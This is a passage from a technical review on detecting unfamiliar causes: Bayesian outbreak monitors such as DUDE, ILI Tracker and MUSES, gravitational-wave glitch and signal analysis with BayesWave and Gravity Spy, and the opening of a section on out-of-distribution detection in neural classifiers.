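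The background for 14 September came entirely from June, July and the first days of August. Any illness that regularly returns with the school year could therefore look new. Aronis and colleagues plot the results for all five years but don't report how many false alarms occurred in the four years without a known new outbreak, which would have helped to check for this problem.

### Hiding known diseases from DUDE

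To get more than one test, Aronis and colleagues treated three diseases they had laboratory results for as if they were unknown. They put the patients who had tested positive for influenza back among the unexplained ones, and did the same separately for RSV and human metapneumovirus. Each disease had an outbreak in each of the five years, which made 15 tests. They used the laboratory results to date the start of each outbreak, defined as the first of seven consecutive weekly windows with unusually many positive tests compared with June to September. Then they varied the alarm threshold and plotted the average detection delay against the average number of false alarms.

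A few unusual patients can go unnoticed among hundreds of ordinary ones, so they also tried comparing only the 30% of recent patients whose findings were least typical of the period with background patients selected the same way. In the 15 tests, this shortened the delay at almost every false-alarm rate. Selecting 10%, 50%, 70% or 90% also helped, but less.

The improved method failed on the real outbreak of September 2014. The Bayes factor rose slightly but never reached 1. Aronis and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps children with enterovirus D68 had such ordinary symptoms that the selection removed many of them, along with the change in rates that had triggered the original alarm. Without the 2014 outbreak in the records, the 15 tests would have been a good reason to adopt the selection rule. Tests that remove the models of familiar diseases are therefore an unreliable guide to how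 a monitor will handle an unfamiliar one. The tests in which Smyth hid known antenna faults have the same weakness.

DUDE also can't use most of its data, because it depends on laboratory tests. Only 32,249 of 941,499 reports, about 3%, came from patients with usable results for all four viruses. Aronis and colleagues suggest modelling the known diseases instead, so that the monitor can include all patients.

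### ILI Tracker: four known diseases and a predictive check

Three of DUDE's seven designers, including Cooper, took that approach with new colleagues in ILI Tracker. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* (Aronis, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which covers all the patients in five emergency departments in and around Pittsburgh, about 700 a day. The researchers used four years of records to build a Bayesian network for each of DUDE's four viruses and a fifth for "other". Unlike DUDE, ILI Tracker allows some findings to depend on one another.

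The team trained the "other" network on 59,428 visits in August, when the four viruses are scarce, so it represents the injuries, heart attacks and other familiar problems of a normal summer. It is therefore not a catch-all, and ILI Tracker has a closed list of possible causes.

Each morning, the prior weight of a disease is roughly its estimated share of the previous day's patients. Bayes' rule turns this weight into a probability for each new patient, and the sum of these probabilities is the expected number of cases. If 20 patients each have a 10% chance of influenza and 30 others each have a 20% chance, the expected number is eight, and influenza's prior weight for the next day is about 8/50, or 16%. Over the test year, from June 2014 to May 2015, the expected daily numbers correlated with laboratory-confirmed cases at 0.81 for influenza and between 0.51 and 0.72 for the other three viruses.

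ILI Tracker looks for new diseases with a predictive check. It calculates how probable each day's findings are under its five networks and compares the result with up to 60 previous days. It uses the share of those days that were even less probable as a p-value, and counts a day as unusual if its p-value is 0.01 or below.

The first unusual day in the outbreak was 25 August 2014. Eight of that day's ten least probable patients had signs of respiratory illness. Four more unusual days followed within a week, starting on 2 September. By 9 September there were enough data to list the findings that were more common than expected, and these again matched enterovirus D68. Fever was not among the top ten findings. In the same weeks, the children's hospital in Pittsburgh was treating a surge of children with asthma attacks and breathing trouble, and rapid tests for influenza and RSV were negative.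 The team infers from the symptoms and timing that the virus was enterovirus D68, but cites no laboratory confirmation for these patients.

The alarm rule is looser than a p-value threshold of 0.01 suggests. With 60 days to compare, the smallest p-value above zero is 1/60, or 0.017, so a day can count as unusual only if it is less probable than all 60 days before it. If nothing is changing and the days are independent, each of the 61 days is equally likely to be the least probable, so the chance of an alarm is 1/61. That would produce about six alarms a year, or five in the ten months after the first 60 days. The article lists seven alarms, including the five in August and September, one on 24 November and one on 13 May.

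The total is therefore close to what chance would produce, and the alarm of 25 August is weak evidence by itself. The four alarms in one week are much stronger evidence. If days were independent, the chance of four in a given week would be about one in 400,000. Real days aren't independent, however, and any steady change, such as a gradual rise in the number of patients, can set a series of new records. The team could not identify the cause of the November alarm, which came while RSV and influenza were both spreading.

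The rule also makes a long outbreak hard to follow. DUDE leaves a two-week gap between its background and its recent patients, but ILI Tracker compares each day with the 60 days immediately before it. After one unusual day, the next must be even less probable to raise an alarm. An outbreak that reaches a steady level therefore stops raising alarms even though patients keep arriving.

### Patients assigned to RSV

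In the months before January 2015, ILI Tracker estimated many more RSV cases than laboratories confirmed. Aronis and colleagues suggest that the excess may have been enterovirus D68. RSV causes wheezing and breathing trouble in small children, so it was probably the closest match for enterovirus D68 among the five entries on the closed list. Some of the excess may have been real RSV, because doctors do not test every patient. But the timing and the negative rapid tests at the children's hospital make it plausible that ILI Tracker attributed enterovirus cases to RSV.

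Absorption can also weaken the alarm. Suppose that a child's findings are five times as probable under RSV as under "other", and consider only those two entries. With a prior of 3% for RSV, the child has a 13% probability of having it. If many such children come and the prior rises to 10%, the probability for the next child is 36%. The higher prior also makes the findings 25% more probable than before. As the monitor adapts to the outbreak by counting it as RSV, each new patient contributes less to an alarm.

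A catch-all included as an alternative to RSV for explaining these patients' illnesses might have reduced this effect, depending on its prior weight and how widely it spread its probability. ILI Tracker has no such component, and nobody has run DUDE's uniform rates alongside the four disease models on the same patients.

### A copied outbreak and an autoregressive alarm

The team then tested ILI Tracker with an artificial outbreak. They copied the records of 2,787 patients from September 2014 who had an upper respiratory infection, respiratory distress or chest wall retractions, and added the copies to the data for March 2015, when the known viruses were active. ILI Tracker signalled on the second day, after 152 of the copies had arrived. Without the copies, it gave no signal in March.

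This was an easy test in some respects. The copies added about 13% to the number of patients, and the increase was nearly at its full size from the first day, whereas a real outbreak starts with a few cases. The researchers had also chosen to copy patients with respiratory problems, from a month that had already set off alarms. But the test shows that ordinary winter illness did not hide an increase of this size.

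For comparison, the team built a monitor with no disease models. It predicts the number of patients with each finding from the counts of the previous seven days, a method called autoregression. Days with improbable counts then go through the same 60-day check. ILI Tracker detected the August and September outbreak 14 days earlier than the autoregressive monitor and with a stronger signal. The two also differed in their weaker signals at other times of the year. An autoregressive forecast rises along with a growing outbreak, which may explain part of that monitor's delay. Modeling the known diseases appears to have helped, but the 14-day difference comes from a single outbreak, and the team did not set the two monitors to the same false-alarm rate.

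### A symptom that neither system recorded

In rare cases, enterovirus D68 leads to acute flaccid myelitis, a disease of the spinal cord that paralyses children's limbs. Paralysis was not among DUDE's 65 findings, and the software that extracted ILI Tracker's 79 findings was not designed to record neurological problems. Clinicians had chosen both lists for their relevance to influenza-like illness. An unmodelled disease can be obvious to a doctor but leave no trace in the monitor's data, and then the catch-all cannot detect it, however widely it spreads its probability.

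Adding paralysis to DUDE's list might not have been enough. Suppose that none of 1,000 background patients was paralysed but three of 500 recent patients are. The estimated background rate is then 1 in 1,002, and the probability of seeing three paralysed patients from background illness alone is 0.013. If 100 of the 500 have a new disease, a uniform distribution over its rate of paralysis makes every number of paralysed patients from 0 to 100 about equally likely, so three has a probability of 0.0099. The three patients would therefore count slightly against a new disease. If only ten patients had the new disease, the same three would favour it by a factor of about seven. For a symptom that is rare even among the sick, a distribution that favoured low rates would make the change easier to detect than a uniform one.

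### What one outbreak in two cities can show

The dates put the two systems' results next to what people already knew:

| 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August | Kansas City hospital alerts the CDC |
| 23 August | Chicago hospital alerts the CDC |
| 25 August | ILI Tracker's first unusual day, Pittsburgh |
| From 2 September | Four more unusual days within a week, Pittsburgh |
| 8 September | Salt Lake City hospital suspects enterovirus D68 |
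| 14 September | DUDE's Bayes factor passes 1, Salt Lake County |
| 23 September | CDC confirms the virus in Utah |

Doctors in the worst-hit cities detected the outbreak before either system did, but the comparison is not quite fair because nobody ran the systems in Kansas City or Chicago. An alarm in Pittsburgh on 2 September could still have helped, because it would have come with a list of unusual patients to test. ILI Tracker runs in less than ten minutes a day, so computing time would not have been an obstacle.

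The systems detected the same epidemic in two places, so the two detections count as one success. A monitor that would miss two out of three new outbreaks still has a one-in-three chance of detecting the only one in its test. The researchers also knew that the outbreak was in the records. Even if they did not deliberately tune the systems to it, they could recognise a September alarm as a success, whereas the November alarm matches no known outbreak, so nobody can say whether it was false.

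The 2014 outbreak was also the largest outbreak of enterovirus D68 ever reported. When the virus returned to St. Louis in 2016, it put fewer children in hospital. Srinivasan, Niesen and Storch (2018), in *Enterovirus D68 Surveillance, St. Louis, Missouri, USA, 2016*, conclude that doctors might have missed the 2016 outbreak without continuing surveillance and specific tests. That smaller outbreak would be a harder and more informative test of a catch-all component.

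Old records are good for measuring how often a monitor raises false alarms, because they contain years of ordinary illness that no simulation reproduces. They can also reveal a bad design, as they did with DUDE's selection rule. They are less reliable for measuring how long a monitor takes to detect an outbreak, because reports and test results that are complete in an archive may have reached the hospital's computers days late.

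Ye, Espino and colleagues (2026), in *Using Over-the-Counter Retail Medication Sales to Detect and Track Influenza-Like Illnesses*, applied ILI Tracker's approach to another new disease, COVID-19, using pharmacy sales from 270 stores in the Pittsburgh area. They estimated how likely customers with influenza-like illness and other customers were to buy each of seven kinds of product, then looked for days whose sales were improbable under both sets of estimates. The likelihood of the observed sales fell sharply in March 2020. Influenza-like illness estimated from the sales also rose before confirmed COVID-19 cases did in local emergency departments. However, testing was scarce at the time, and some of the unusual purchases may have come from healthy people worried by the news.

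The newer system fixes some of ILI Tracker's weaknesses. It compares each product's sales on a given day with sales from a period that ended eight days earlier, so a growing outbreak distorts the comparison less. It also corrects for making 6,284 of these comparisons, to limit the share of alarms that are false. Ye and colleagues calculate the average likelihood per purchase as well as the day's total. The total falls when customers buy an unusual mixture of products or simply buy more. A total over patients has the same ambiguity, so ILI Tracker's September alarms may have come partly from an increase in the number of patients.

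### MUSES: new categories from nurses' notes

All these monitors depend on a list of findings or products chosen in advance, but MUSES (multidimensional semantic scan) does not. In *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats*, Nobles, Lall and colleagues (2022) developed it to analyze chief complaints, the few words a nurse types about why a patient has come, such as "cough and nasal congestion × 2 days".

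MUSES uses a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. One topic might give high probabilities to "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea", and another to "cough" and "breath". MUSES learns 25 topics from old complaints and keeps them fixed. It then learns 25 more from recent complaints, choosing them to differ as much as possible from the old ones. These emerging topics serve as a catch-all, but MUSES learns their word probabilities from the data.

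The program assigns each patient to a topic, then searches for groups that are larger than expected. The patients in a group share an emerging topic, an age range, and a arrival window of one to three hours, and the group can cover one hospital or all of them and one sex or both. For each group, the program calculates a likelihood ratio that compares the observed number of patients with the expected number. Because it checks so many groups, it repeats the search on randomised data to estimate how high the highest ratio would be by chance.

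Nobles and colleagues ran MUSES on 28 million visits to 53 New York hospitals between 2010 and 2016. They compared it with a program that looks for individual words that have become more frequent. Health department staff rated a mix of the 500 highest-scoring groups from each program, without knowing which program had found which. They judged 320 of MUSES's groups (64%) to be meaningful, compared with 246 (49%) of the keyword program's. To find 100 meaningful groups, staff would have had to read 159 reports from MUSES or 225 from the keyword program. The keyword program's errors included misspellings and common words such as "left".

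"Meaningful" is a low standard, since it includes car accidents. Among the top 200 groups, the staff considered 26 from MUSES and 17 from the other program highly relevant to public health. The study does not measure how many real events either program missed, because nobody has a full list of them. It improves on the tests on enterovirus D68 by covering hundreds of events of many kinds and using raters who did not know which program to favour.

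### Letting staff correct the alarms

More than half of the top 200 groups were real but of no use to the department, including 28 about car accidents and eight about drunkenness. Nobles and colleagues therefore let staff mark topics to ignore or monitor. Marked topics join the fixed ones, which pushes the emerging topics away from them. MUSES then skips the ignored topics and searches the monitored and emerging ones.

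Staff compared the two versions on records from January to September 2016. Every day they rated the five highest-scoring groups from each, without knowing which version had produced them, and every two weeks their ratings updated the version with feedback:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant groups | 32 | 49 |
| Types of event among them | 18 | 24 |
| Groups resembling those marked "ignore" | 78 | 3 |
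| Groups resembling those marked "monitor" | 8 | 18 |

Of the 49 relevant groups, 18 came from topics that staff had asked to monitor, such as carbon monoxide poisoning and smoke inhalation, which had in effect become known causes. The other 31 came from emerging topics and covered 24 types of event. The version without feedback found about 31 groups in total, but they covered 18 types. Removing the routine alarms seems to have allowed more variety among the five groups that staff saw each day. The extra finds included five people exposed to lead paint and six with anaemia and synthetic marijuana use.

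The feedback resembles what the Edinburgh researchers did by hand when they removed recurring patterns from the X-factor. But it can also hide a new hazard that looks like something staff have chosen to ignore. Nobles and colleagues mention synthetic marijuana contaminated with rat poison, which caused unexplained bleeding in more than 90 people in 2018. If a department had told MUSES to ignore drug use, and the first patients' complaints mainly mentioned the drug, the program could have hidden those cases. The experiment measured how much feedback reduced unwanted alarms, but it did not include a planted hazard of this kind.

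### COVID-19 in New York

MUSES also processed New York's complaints from March to June 2020, after learning its fixed topics from January and February. Of the 33 highest-scoring groups, 29 occurred between 18 March and 5 April and were most likely COVID-19. Emerging topics produced 32 of the 33 groups, having become specialised in coughs and fevers because so many patients had them. Nobles and colleagues had expected these symptoms to go to the fixed respiratory topics, so they searched those as well.

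This is evidence that MUSES can detect a huge outbreak with ordinary symptoms, but it doesn't show much about how early. The city had confirmed its first case on 1 March, and the earliest group on the list, a cluster of smoke inhalation and coughs that probably included some COVID-19 patients, dates from 17 March. Ten of the 29 groups contained the words "covid", "19" or "coronavirus", so by then patients and nurses were using the name of the disease. Weaker groups may have appeared earlier without making the list. For much of the period, MUSES assigned complaints of cough and fever to the old topics, and Nobles and colleagues expect this to make it less sensitive to small outbreaks with common symptoms. Pittsburgh's enterovirus patients may have been absorbed into RSV in the same way.

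### Looking for doctors' suspicions

Researchers have published little else on new diseases in clinical text. A review by Martinez, Rozova and colleagues (2026), *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing for Infectious Disease*, found only three papers on emerging or unknown diseases, two of which describe MUSES and ILI Tracker. The third describes a classifier that sorts infections into known and unknown.

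A group at the US Department of Veterans Affairs has tried programs that look for signs that a doctor found a case strange, rather than for symptoms. Kalvesmaki, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Themes to Support Identification of Emerging Infections Diseases*, read 100 notes, including some about early COVID-19 and mpox patients. The doctors had used phrases such as "unusual presentation", insisted on particular tests, isolated patients, and recorded patients' travel and contacts.

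Peterson, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Early Signals From Emerging Public Health Events Using Natural Language Processing*, then built programs to find some of these signs in the notes from 33 million emergency visits. One program looks for sentences in which a doctor reports having contacted a health authority. In a test on sentences that a reviewer had labelled, 79% of those it picked were correct, and it found 70% of all such sentences. It found at least one such sentence in the notes of 56% of 27 early COVID-19 patients, 36% of 28 mpox patients and 6% of 147 dengue patients. The lower rate for dengue is encouraging, since doctors have less reason to call the authorities about a familiar disease, but the COVID-19 and mpox groups are very small.

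Another program looks for mentions of contact with animals. It finds 96% of them, and 98% of its picks are correct. A program for other exposures found only 29% of the environmental ones. All of these methods depend on what a doctor asks and writes down. A doctor who mistakes the first case of a new disease for asthma will not call anyone, and the note will look like any other asthma note. Symptom monitors such as DUDE can in principle detect a hundred such cases together, so the two approaches could complement each other.

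The Veterans Affairs group already uses its programs to look for patients who may have caught H5N1 bird flu. Kotz (2025), in *Generative AI Uncovers Undetected Bird Flu Exposure Risks in Maryland Emergency Departments*, reports a similar search with a large language model at the University of Maryland. According to Dark Daily's *New Study AI Could Boost Detection of Bird Flu in Human Patients* (2025), the model processed the notes of 13,494 visits and flagged 76. Reviewers confirmed a recent, relevant exposure to animals in 14 patients. This was a search for a known cause, since the researchers had to specify the virus and the exposures.

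Language models may help a catch-all more by replacing its fixed list of findings. *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* (Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues, 2025) used them to extract symptoms from the admission notes of 104,248 patients with possible infections, and found them about as accurate as physicians. A monitor that used a language model this way could include paralysis and thousands of other findings, but DUDE's designers warn that a longer list makes it easier to mistake chance variation for a new disease.

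None of this newer work on notes measures how early a new outbreak would trigger an alarm. *EHRAdapt* (2026) adapts language models to health records and tests how well they recognise infections in individual patients. The paper says that such tests do not measure outbreak detection or the lead time of an alert.

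## Gravitational-wave detectors: signals and instrument faults of unknown shape

Gravitational-wave astronomers deal with two kinds of unmodelled cause, astronomical signals of a shape nobody has predicted and detector faults nobody foresaw. Many of the short bursts of noise that the detectors produce, called glitches, come from such faults, so an unfamiliar burst may be either a new kind of signal or a glitch.

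The two LIGO detectors are in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, and a third, Virgo, is in Italy. Each LIGO detector uses a laser to compare the lengths of two perpendicular arms, each 4 km long. A passing gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other. For the first wave detected, the difference in length peaked at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly 1/400 of the width of a proton.

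An instrument this sensitive also picks up trains, thunder and faulty electronics. Littenberg, Kanner and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling high confidence detections of gravitational-wave bursts*, put the glitch rate in LIGO's 2009–2010 run at between one a second and one every ten seconds in each detector. Staff discard data when other sensors record a disturbance, but many glitches don't show up in those sensors. *Advancing Glitch Classification in Gravity Spy* (2024) describes the origins of many glitches as still largely unknown.

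### Two catch-alls built from the same parts

Cornish and Littenberg (2014), in *BayesWave*, introduced a program that compares three explanations for a short stretch of data: ordinary background noise, noise plus a glitch, and noise plus a gravitational wave. It has no fixed shape for either the glitch or the wave. It builds both from wavelets, brief oscillations that swell and fade:

$$\Psi(t)=A\,e^{-(t-t_0)^2/\tau^2}\cos\bigl(2\pi f_0(t-t_0)+\phi_0\bigr),\qquad \tau=\frac{Q}{2\pi f_0}$$

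Five numbers describe a wavelet: its strength $A$, time $t_0$, frequency $f_0$, phase $\phi_0$ and "quality factor" $Q$, which determines how many cycles the wavelet lasts. A sum of several wavelets can approximate almost any short burst. The program searches by randomly adding, removing and adjusting wavelets, typically with a limit of 20 wavelets.

BayesWave has two catch-all components, one for unknown signals and one for unknown faults. They differ only in how they treat the detectors. A gravitational wave crosses both LIGO sites within 10 milliseconds and has nearly the same shape at each, so the signal model uses one set of wavelets for both, plus four numbers for the wave's direction and polarisation. A glitch starts in one instrument, so the glitch model fits each detector separately. If a burst needs $N$ wavelets, the signal model has $5N+4$ parameters and the glitch model has $5N$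 for every detector. With ten wavelets and two detectors, the signal model has 54 parameters and the glitch model has 100. With a single detector and a single wavelet, BayesWave cannot distinguish a signal from a glitch.

### How averaging penalises complexity

As in the cough example, the marginal likelihood is an average over everything uncertain. Suppose every frequency from 16 to 512 Hz is equally likely beforehand, and the data narrow a wavelet's frequency to a range of about 5 Hz. Only about 1% of the possible frequencies fit, so the average likelihood is about a hundredth of the likelihood at the best fit. Littenberg and colleagues call this fraction the Occam factor. Averaging over the wavelet's other parameters lowers the marginal likelihood further.

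Suppose that the combined penalty for a wavelet's five parameters is a factor of 1,000. Adding a wavelet is then justified only if it makes the data more than 1,000 times as probable at the best fit. A wavelet that captures a feature with a signal-to-noise ratio of $r$ multiplies the likelihood by about $e^{r^2/2}$. This factor is about 90 for a ratio of 3, which is too small to justify the wavelet, and about 270,000 for a ratio of 5, so the program would keep it.

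The same penalty identifies signals without a template. If both detectors record the same one-wavelet burst, both models fit equally well, but the penalty of a factor of 1,000 applies twice to the glitch model and only once to the signal model. Ignoring the four extra numbers, the Bayes factor is 1,000 in favour of a signal. For a burst of three wavelets it is a billion. If the two detectors record different shapes, the signal model cannot fit both, and the Bayes factor favours the glitch model.

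The factor of 1,000 is also roughly the odds against an unrelated glitch in the second detector happening to match the first. This gives a simple estimate of how often glitches will imitate a signal with Bayes factor $B$:

$$\text{false-alarm rate}\approx\frac{\text{rate of coincident glitches}}{B}$$

Littenberg and colleagues estimated that glitches coincided about once every 100 seconds. In the example, a one-wavelet match would then occur by chance about once a day, and a three-wavelet match about once in 3,200 years. BayesWave therefore gives more weight to a burst's complexity than to its loudness, which is useful because very loud glitches are common.

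### Testing BayesWave on old LIGO data

Astronomers can count false alarms using a method unavailable to hospitals. They shift one detector's record by a second or more, so that a real wave no longer lines up across the detectors and any remaining match is a coincidence. Repeating this with many different shifts turns a few weeks of data into the equivalent of decades or centuries of signal-free noise. The method misses disturbances that strike both sites at once, so staff look for those separately.

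*Leveraging waveform complexity for confident detection of gravitational waves* (Kanner, Littenberg and colleagues, 2015) used 51 days of data from 2010, which yielded 70 years of shifted noise. BayesWave is too slow to analyse everything, so an older program, Coherent WaveBurst (cWB), first picked out bursts that looked alike in both detectors. The team added two kinds of simulated signal to the real data. One was a burst of random noise confined to a short time and a limited range of frequencies, which takes many wavelets to fit. BayesWave ranked 80–95% of the simulated bursts of this kind that cWB had picked out above every noise event in the 70 years. cWB's own score ranked essentially none of them that high.

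The other kind was a single wavelet, and BayesWave did no better than cWB on it. Noise events with similar scores occurred once every 3 to 300 years. Two glitches are more likely to share a simple shape than a complex one, so the signals that exactly match BayesWave's building blocks are the hardest for it to confirm.

The comparison somewhat favors BayesWave. Kanner and colleagues ran cWB without the extra filters that a real search would add, and the percentages leave out signals that cWB did not initially pick out. They also dropped a fourth, longer noise burst that did not suit BayesWave's settings. But the false alarms came from real glitches, and their rate roughly matched the simple formula.

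### GW150914 with and without templates

The alternative to a generic search is to look for signals from a list of known causes. Physicists use general relativity to calculate the waves that two black holes or neutron stars emit as they spiral together, and a computer compares each calculated wave, called a template, with the data. The search in LIGO's first observing run used about 250,000 templates. The template search also includes a predictive check, which lowers a burst's score if it matches a template overall but not in some frequency bands.

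GW150914, the first gravitational wave to be detected directly, reached the detectors on 14 September 2015. The live version of cWB reported it as a burst three minutes later, and a second generic program, oLIB, found it within hours. Its frequency rose with time, which suggested two merging objects, and the first mass estimate suggested that they were black holes. The template searches then confirmed the detection.

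The figures below come from two of the papers that the LIGO and Virgo collaborations published on the results. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott, 2016) contains the template figure and both cWB figures, and *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) contains the other two. A value in σ expresses a false-alarm probability as a number of standard deviations of a bell curve. Particle physicists customarily require 5σ for a discovery.

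| Search | Assumption about the shape | How often noise would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | One of about 250,000 calculated waves | Less than once in 203,000 years (over 5.1σ) |
| cWB | Frequency rises with time | Less than once in 22,500 years (4.6σ) |
| cWB | Any shape unlike certain familiar glitches | Once in 8,400 years (4.4σ) |
| oLIB | A single wavelet | About once in 27,000 years |
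| cWB, then BayesWave | 1 to 20 wavelets | Once in 67,400 years |

The ninefold gap between the first two rows only reflects how much time-shifted noise each team produced, and isn't a result of searching without templates. The template search had 608,000 years of noise and cWB had 67,400. GW150914 outranked every noise event in both searches, so each team could report only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. Each then tripled its limit because it had sorted events into three classes.

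The two cWB rows are a fairer measure because they use the same events and the same noise. No longer requiring the frequency to rise admitted four noise events that ranked above GW150914, which made the false-alarm rate at least 2.7 times as high. All four involved "blips", which are common short glitches of unknown origin. Two blips close together in one detector had coincided with one in the other, and cWB's blip filter was designed only for single blips.

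BayesWave reduced the effect of such coincidences without assuming that a signal's frequency rises. Of 2,374 noise events that it analysed, only one ranked above GW150914. The noise event's log Bayes factor was 53.1 ± 3.4, compared with 49.4 ± 0.8 for GW150914. These error ranges overlap, so the order of the two is uncertain.

That one noise event is a reason not to take the Bayes factor literally. At the old rate of one coincidence every 100 seconds, the simple formula puts the chance of such a good match in 67,400 years at less than one in a trillion. The formula assumes that glitches in the two detectors are independent draws from a broad range of shapes. But glitches fall into families with similar shapes, and Abbott and colleagues found that the top-ranked noise events consisted of remarkably similar glitches at the two sites. Littenberg and colleagues had foreseen this possibility and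 recommended that astronomers keep measuring false alarms with shifted data.

GW150914 was loud and lasted only about eight cycles, which suited a generic search. *GW151226* (Abbott, 2016) reports that the next confirmed signal had about a third of the peak strength and lasted about 55 cycles. A live template search identified it within 70 seconds, and later analysis put it above 5σ. A template search can add up all 55 cycles, whereas a generic search has to find the wave's path through the noise without a template. The sensitivity that a generic search loses therefore depends heavily on the signal, and GW150914 shows that loss at its smallest.

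GW150914 also had a shape that theorists had already calculated. Its detection shows that a generic search can detect a known cause before the searches designed for it do, but it doesn't show that a generic search can detect a signal nobody predicted. The reason to run generic searches is to detect sources outside the template list, such as exploding stars or black holes on elongated orbits.

### Sorting the leftovers in Gravity Spy

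BayesWave can classify a burst as a glitch, but it can't identify which part of the detector needs repair. To work that out, staff need to group glitches by shape and find out when each group occurs. The Gravity Spy project, launched in 2016, does this with volunteers and a neural network. Both classify the glitches from spectrograms, images that show how strong each frequency is over time. *Gravity Spy* (2016), the paper that introduced the project, describes 20 initial classes, with names like "Koi Fish" and "Whistle", and a "None of the Above" option for everything else.

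Volunteers use "None of the Above" as a true catch-all, but the network treats it as one more class, learned from examples of earlier misfits. The network gives a new kind of glitch this label only if it scores the glitch higher for this class than for every named class. Unlike Smyth's flat density, the class reserves no probability for shapes far from all the training examples.

The "None of the Above" class became important in LIGO's third observing run, from April 2019 to March 2020. Soni, Berry and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data through detector characterization*, report that the network put 12.2% of Livingston's glitches in this class, making it the third most common there. The ground shook more than usual on days with many of these glitches. Some glitches in the largest class, Scattered Light, also looked wrong because their arches lasted only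 about a quarter of a second. Scattered Light comes from stray laser light bouncing off vibrating equipment, and its arches normally last several seconds.

Staff at Livingston had first noticed the short arches, which the experts called "Fast Scattering", in late 2018. In March 2019 a volunteer proposed much the same glitch as a new class, "Sparrow", later renamed "Crown". Volunteers found more examples with hashtags, shared collections and a search tool that uses the network's internal features to find similar images. They had no access to the detectors' other sensors, but they did read the staff's public logs, so the two discoveries were not completely independent.

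With the new classes in place, the team traced physical causes. One type of Fast Scattering, with about four arches a second, increased with passing trains, logging, thunderstorms and other nearby activity. Tests showed that parts of the equipment resonated near 4 Hz, and engineers planned to damp them. A second type, with about two arches a second, correlated with slow ground motion from ocean waves in the Gulf of Mexico. It may have become visible only because engineers had just reduced the louder, slower scattering about a hundredfold. The experts also defined a class of "Low-frequency Blips", whose cause they could not find.

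### Confident labels for glitches without a class

Soni and colleagues retrained the network with the new classes and ran it on the same data again:

| Share of Livingston's glitches | Old classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered Light, renamed Slow Scattering | 40.3% | 23.2% |
| Fast Scattering | – | 27.1% |
| Low-frequency Blip | – | 7.7% |
| None of the Above | 12.2% | – |

The most common glitch at Livingston had therefore lacked a class of its own. Counting only labels with more than 90% confidence, the two new classes contained about 71,000 glitches, while the old network had labelled only about 24,000 glitches "None of the Above". So at most about a third of the glitches in the new classes could have been confidently labelled "None of the Above" before. Many of the others had been classified as Scattered Light or ordinary Blips.

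The network's confidence scores did not reveal that classes were missing. In a sample of the run's data, retraining with those classes changed 42% of Livingston's labels, but the confidence scores as a whole did not differ significantly between the old and new versions. People noticed the problem because the number of images classed as "None of the Above" was growing and because they inspected the images themselves.

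Retraining created new problems. The experts removed "None of the Above" from the network, so the new version had a closed list of classes. They intended to restore it for later runs. A class built from its first examples can also be too narrow. The volunteers had collected their Crown examples mostly before the run began, when these glitches were quieter. A network trained on those examples classified about 14% of the experts' Fast Scattering glitches, mainly the louder ones, as Slow Scattering.

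### New glitches and classifiers in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the project had 37,000 volunteers. *Hunting for new glitches in LIGO data using community science* (Mackenzie, Berry and colleagues, 2025) investigated two of the classes the volunteers had proposed. One, "Photon Calibrator Meadow", looked like a field of small flames. It occurred at Livingston on 18 August 2024, mostly within an hour, while a device used to calibrate the detector was malfunctioning. The network put most examples into Extremely Loud or Fast Scattering, which had itself been a missing class five years earlier.

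Staff logged the fault on the day it happened, and the volunteers proposed this class eleven weeks later. Gravity Spy therefore explained the odd images but gave no early warning. Mackenzie and colleagues decided not to add the class, because the fault had been fixed and extra classes can confuse both volunteers and the network.

The second proposal, "Vibration", dated from May 2019. The network had sorted these glitches into several known classes, mainly Scattered Light and Scratchy. Mackenzie and colleagues compared the glitch times with microphone records and found that 90% of the Livingston examples coincided with thunderstorms. Some of the rest may come from human activity, such as deliveries of liquid nitrogen. The project will add this class, six years after the proposal. LIGO's experts already knew about thunderstorm glitches, so the new class will mainly make the labels more accurate.

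*Gravity Spy* (2023) reports that volunteers now also receive data from the detectors' other sensors, which should help them look for the causes of faults as well as their shapes. New York's health staff do similar work when they decide which of MUSES's emerging topics to monitor.

*Automatic classification pipeline for glitches in the Virgo detector* (2026) notes that the classifier still sometimes makes wrong predictions with very high confidence. Some Virgo glitches may also fall outside the training distribution of a network trained on LIGO glitches, in which case neither the label nor the confidence is reliable.

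Another weakness of exclusive classes is that a glitch and a signal can overlap. In 2017 a glitch at Livingston coincided with the signal GW170817, and analysts had to subtract the glitch before they could study the source. The early BayesWave comparison also treated "glitch" and "signal" as rival explanations. *GSpyNetTree-O4* (2026) describes a classifier that can report both in the same image. LIGO used it in its fourth run to check the data around possible signals. Depending on the version, it correctly found no problem in 96.0% to 97.1% of samples without a glitch, so staff would have to look into a false warning for about one clean sample in 30.

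## Neural-network classifiers: recognising inputs unlike the training data

Gravity Spy's network gave confident labels to glitches whose classes were missing from its list. Any ordinary neural classifier can make the same mistake. Such a network learns from labelled examples to sort images, sentences or sensor records into a fixed set of classes. An out-of-distribution input is a kind of input that those examples did not include, such as a photograph of an aeroplane given to a classifier trained on cats and dogs.

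The network first calculates a score $z_k$ for each of its $K$ classes. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1 over the training classes, which leaves none for anything else. They depend only on the differences between the scores. If "cat" scores 6 and "dog" scores 1, the probability of "cat" is 99.3%. If they score −14 and −19, it is still 99.3%, although both scores are 20 points lower and the picture may contain neither animal.

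The simplest detector raises an alarm when the highest of these probabilities is low, meaning that the network is undecided. It misses many strange inputs because networks often classify them confidently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with thresholds set so that 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs passed as known. On average, this detector and three similar ones also passed more than 60% of the foreign images. On pictures of striped patterns, all the detectors did about as well as guessing.

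### Bishop's uniform class

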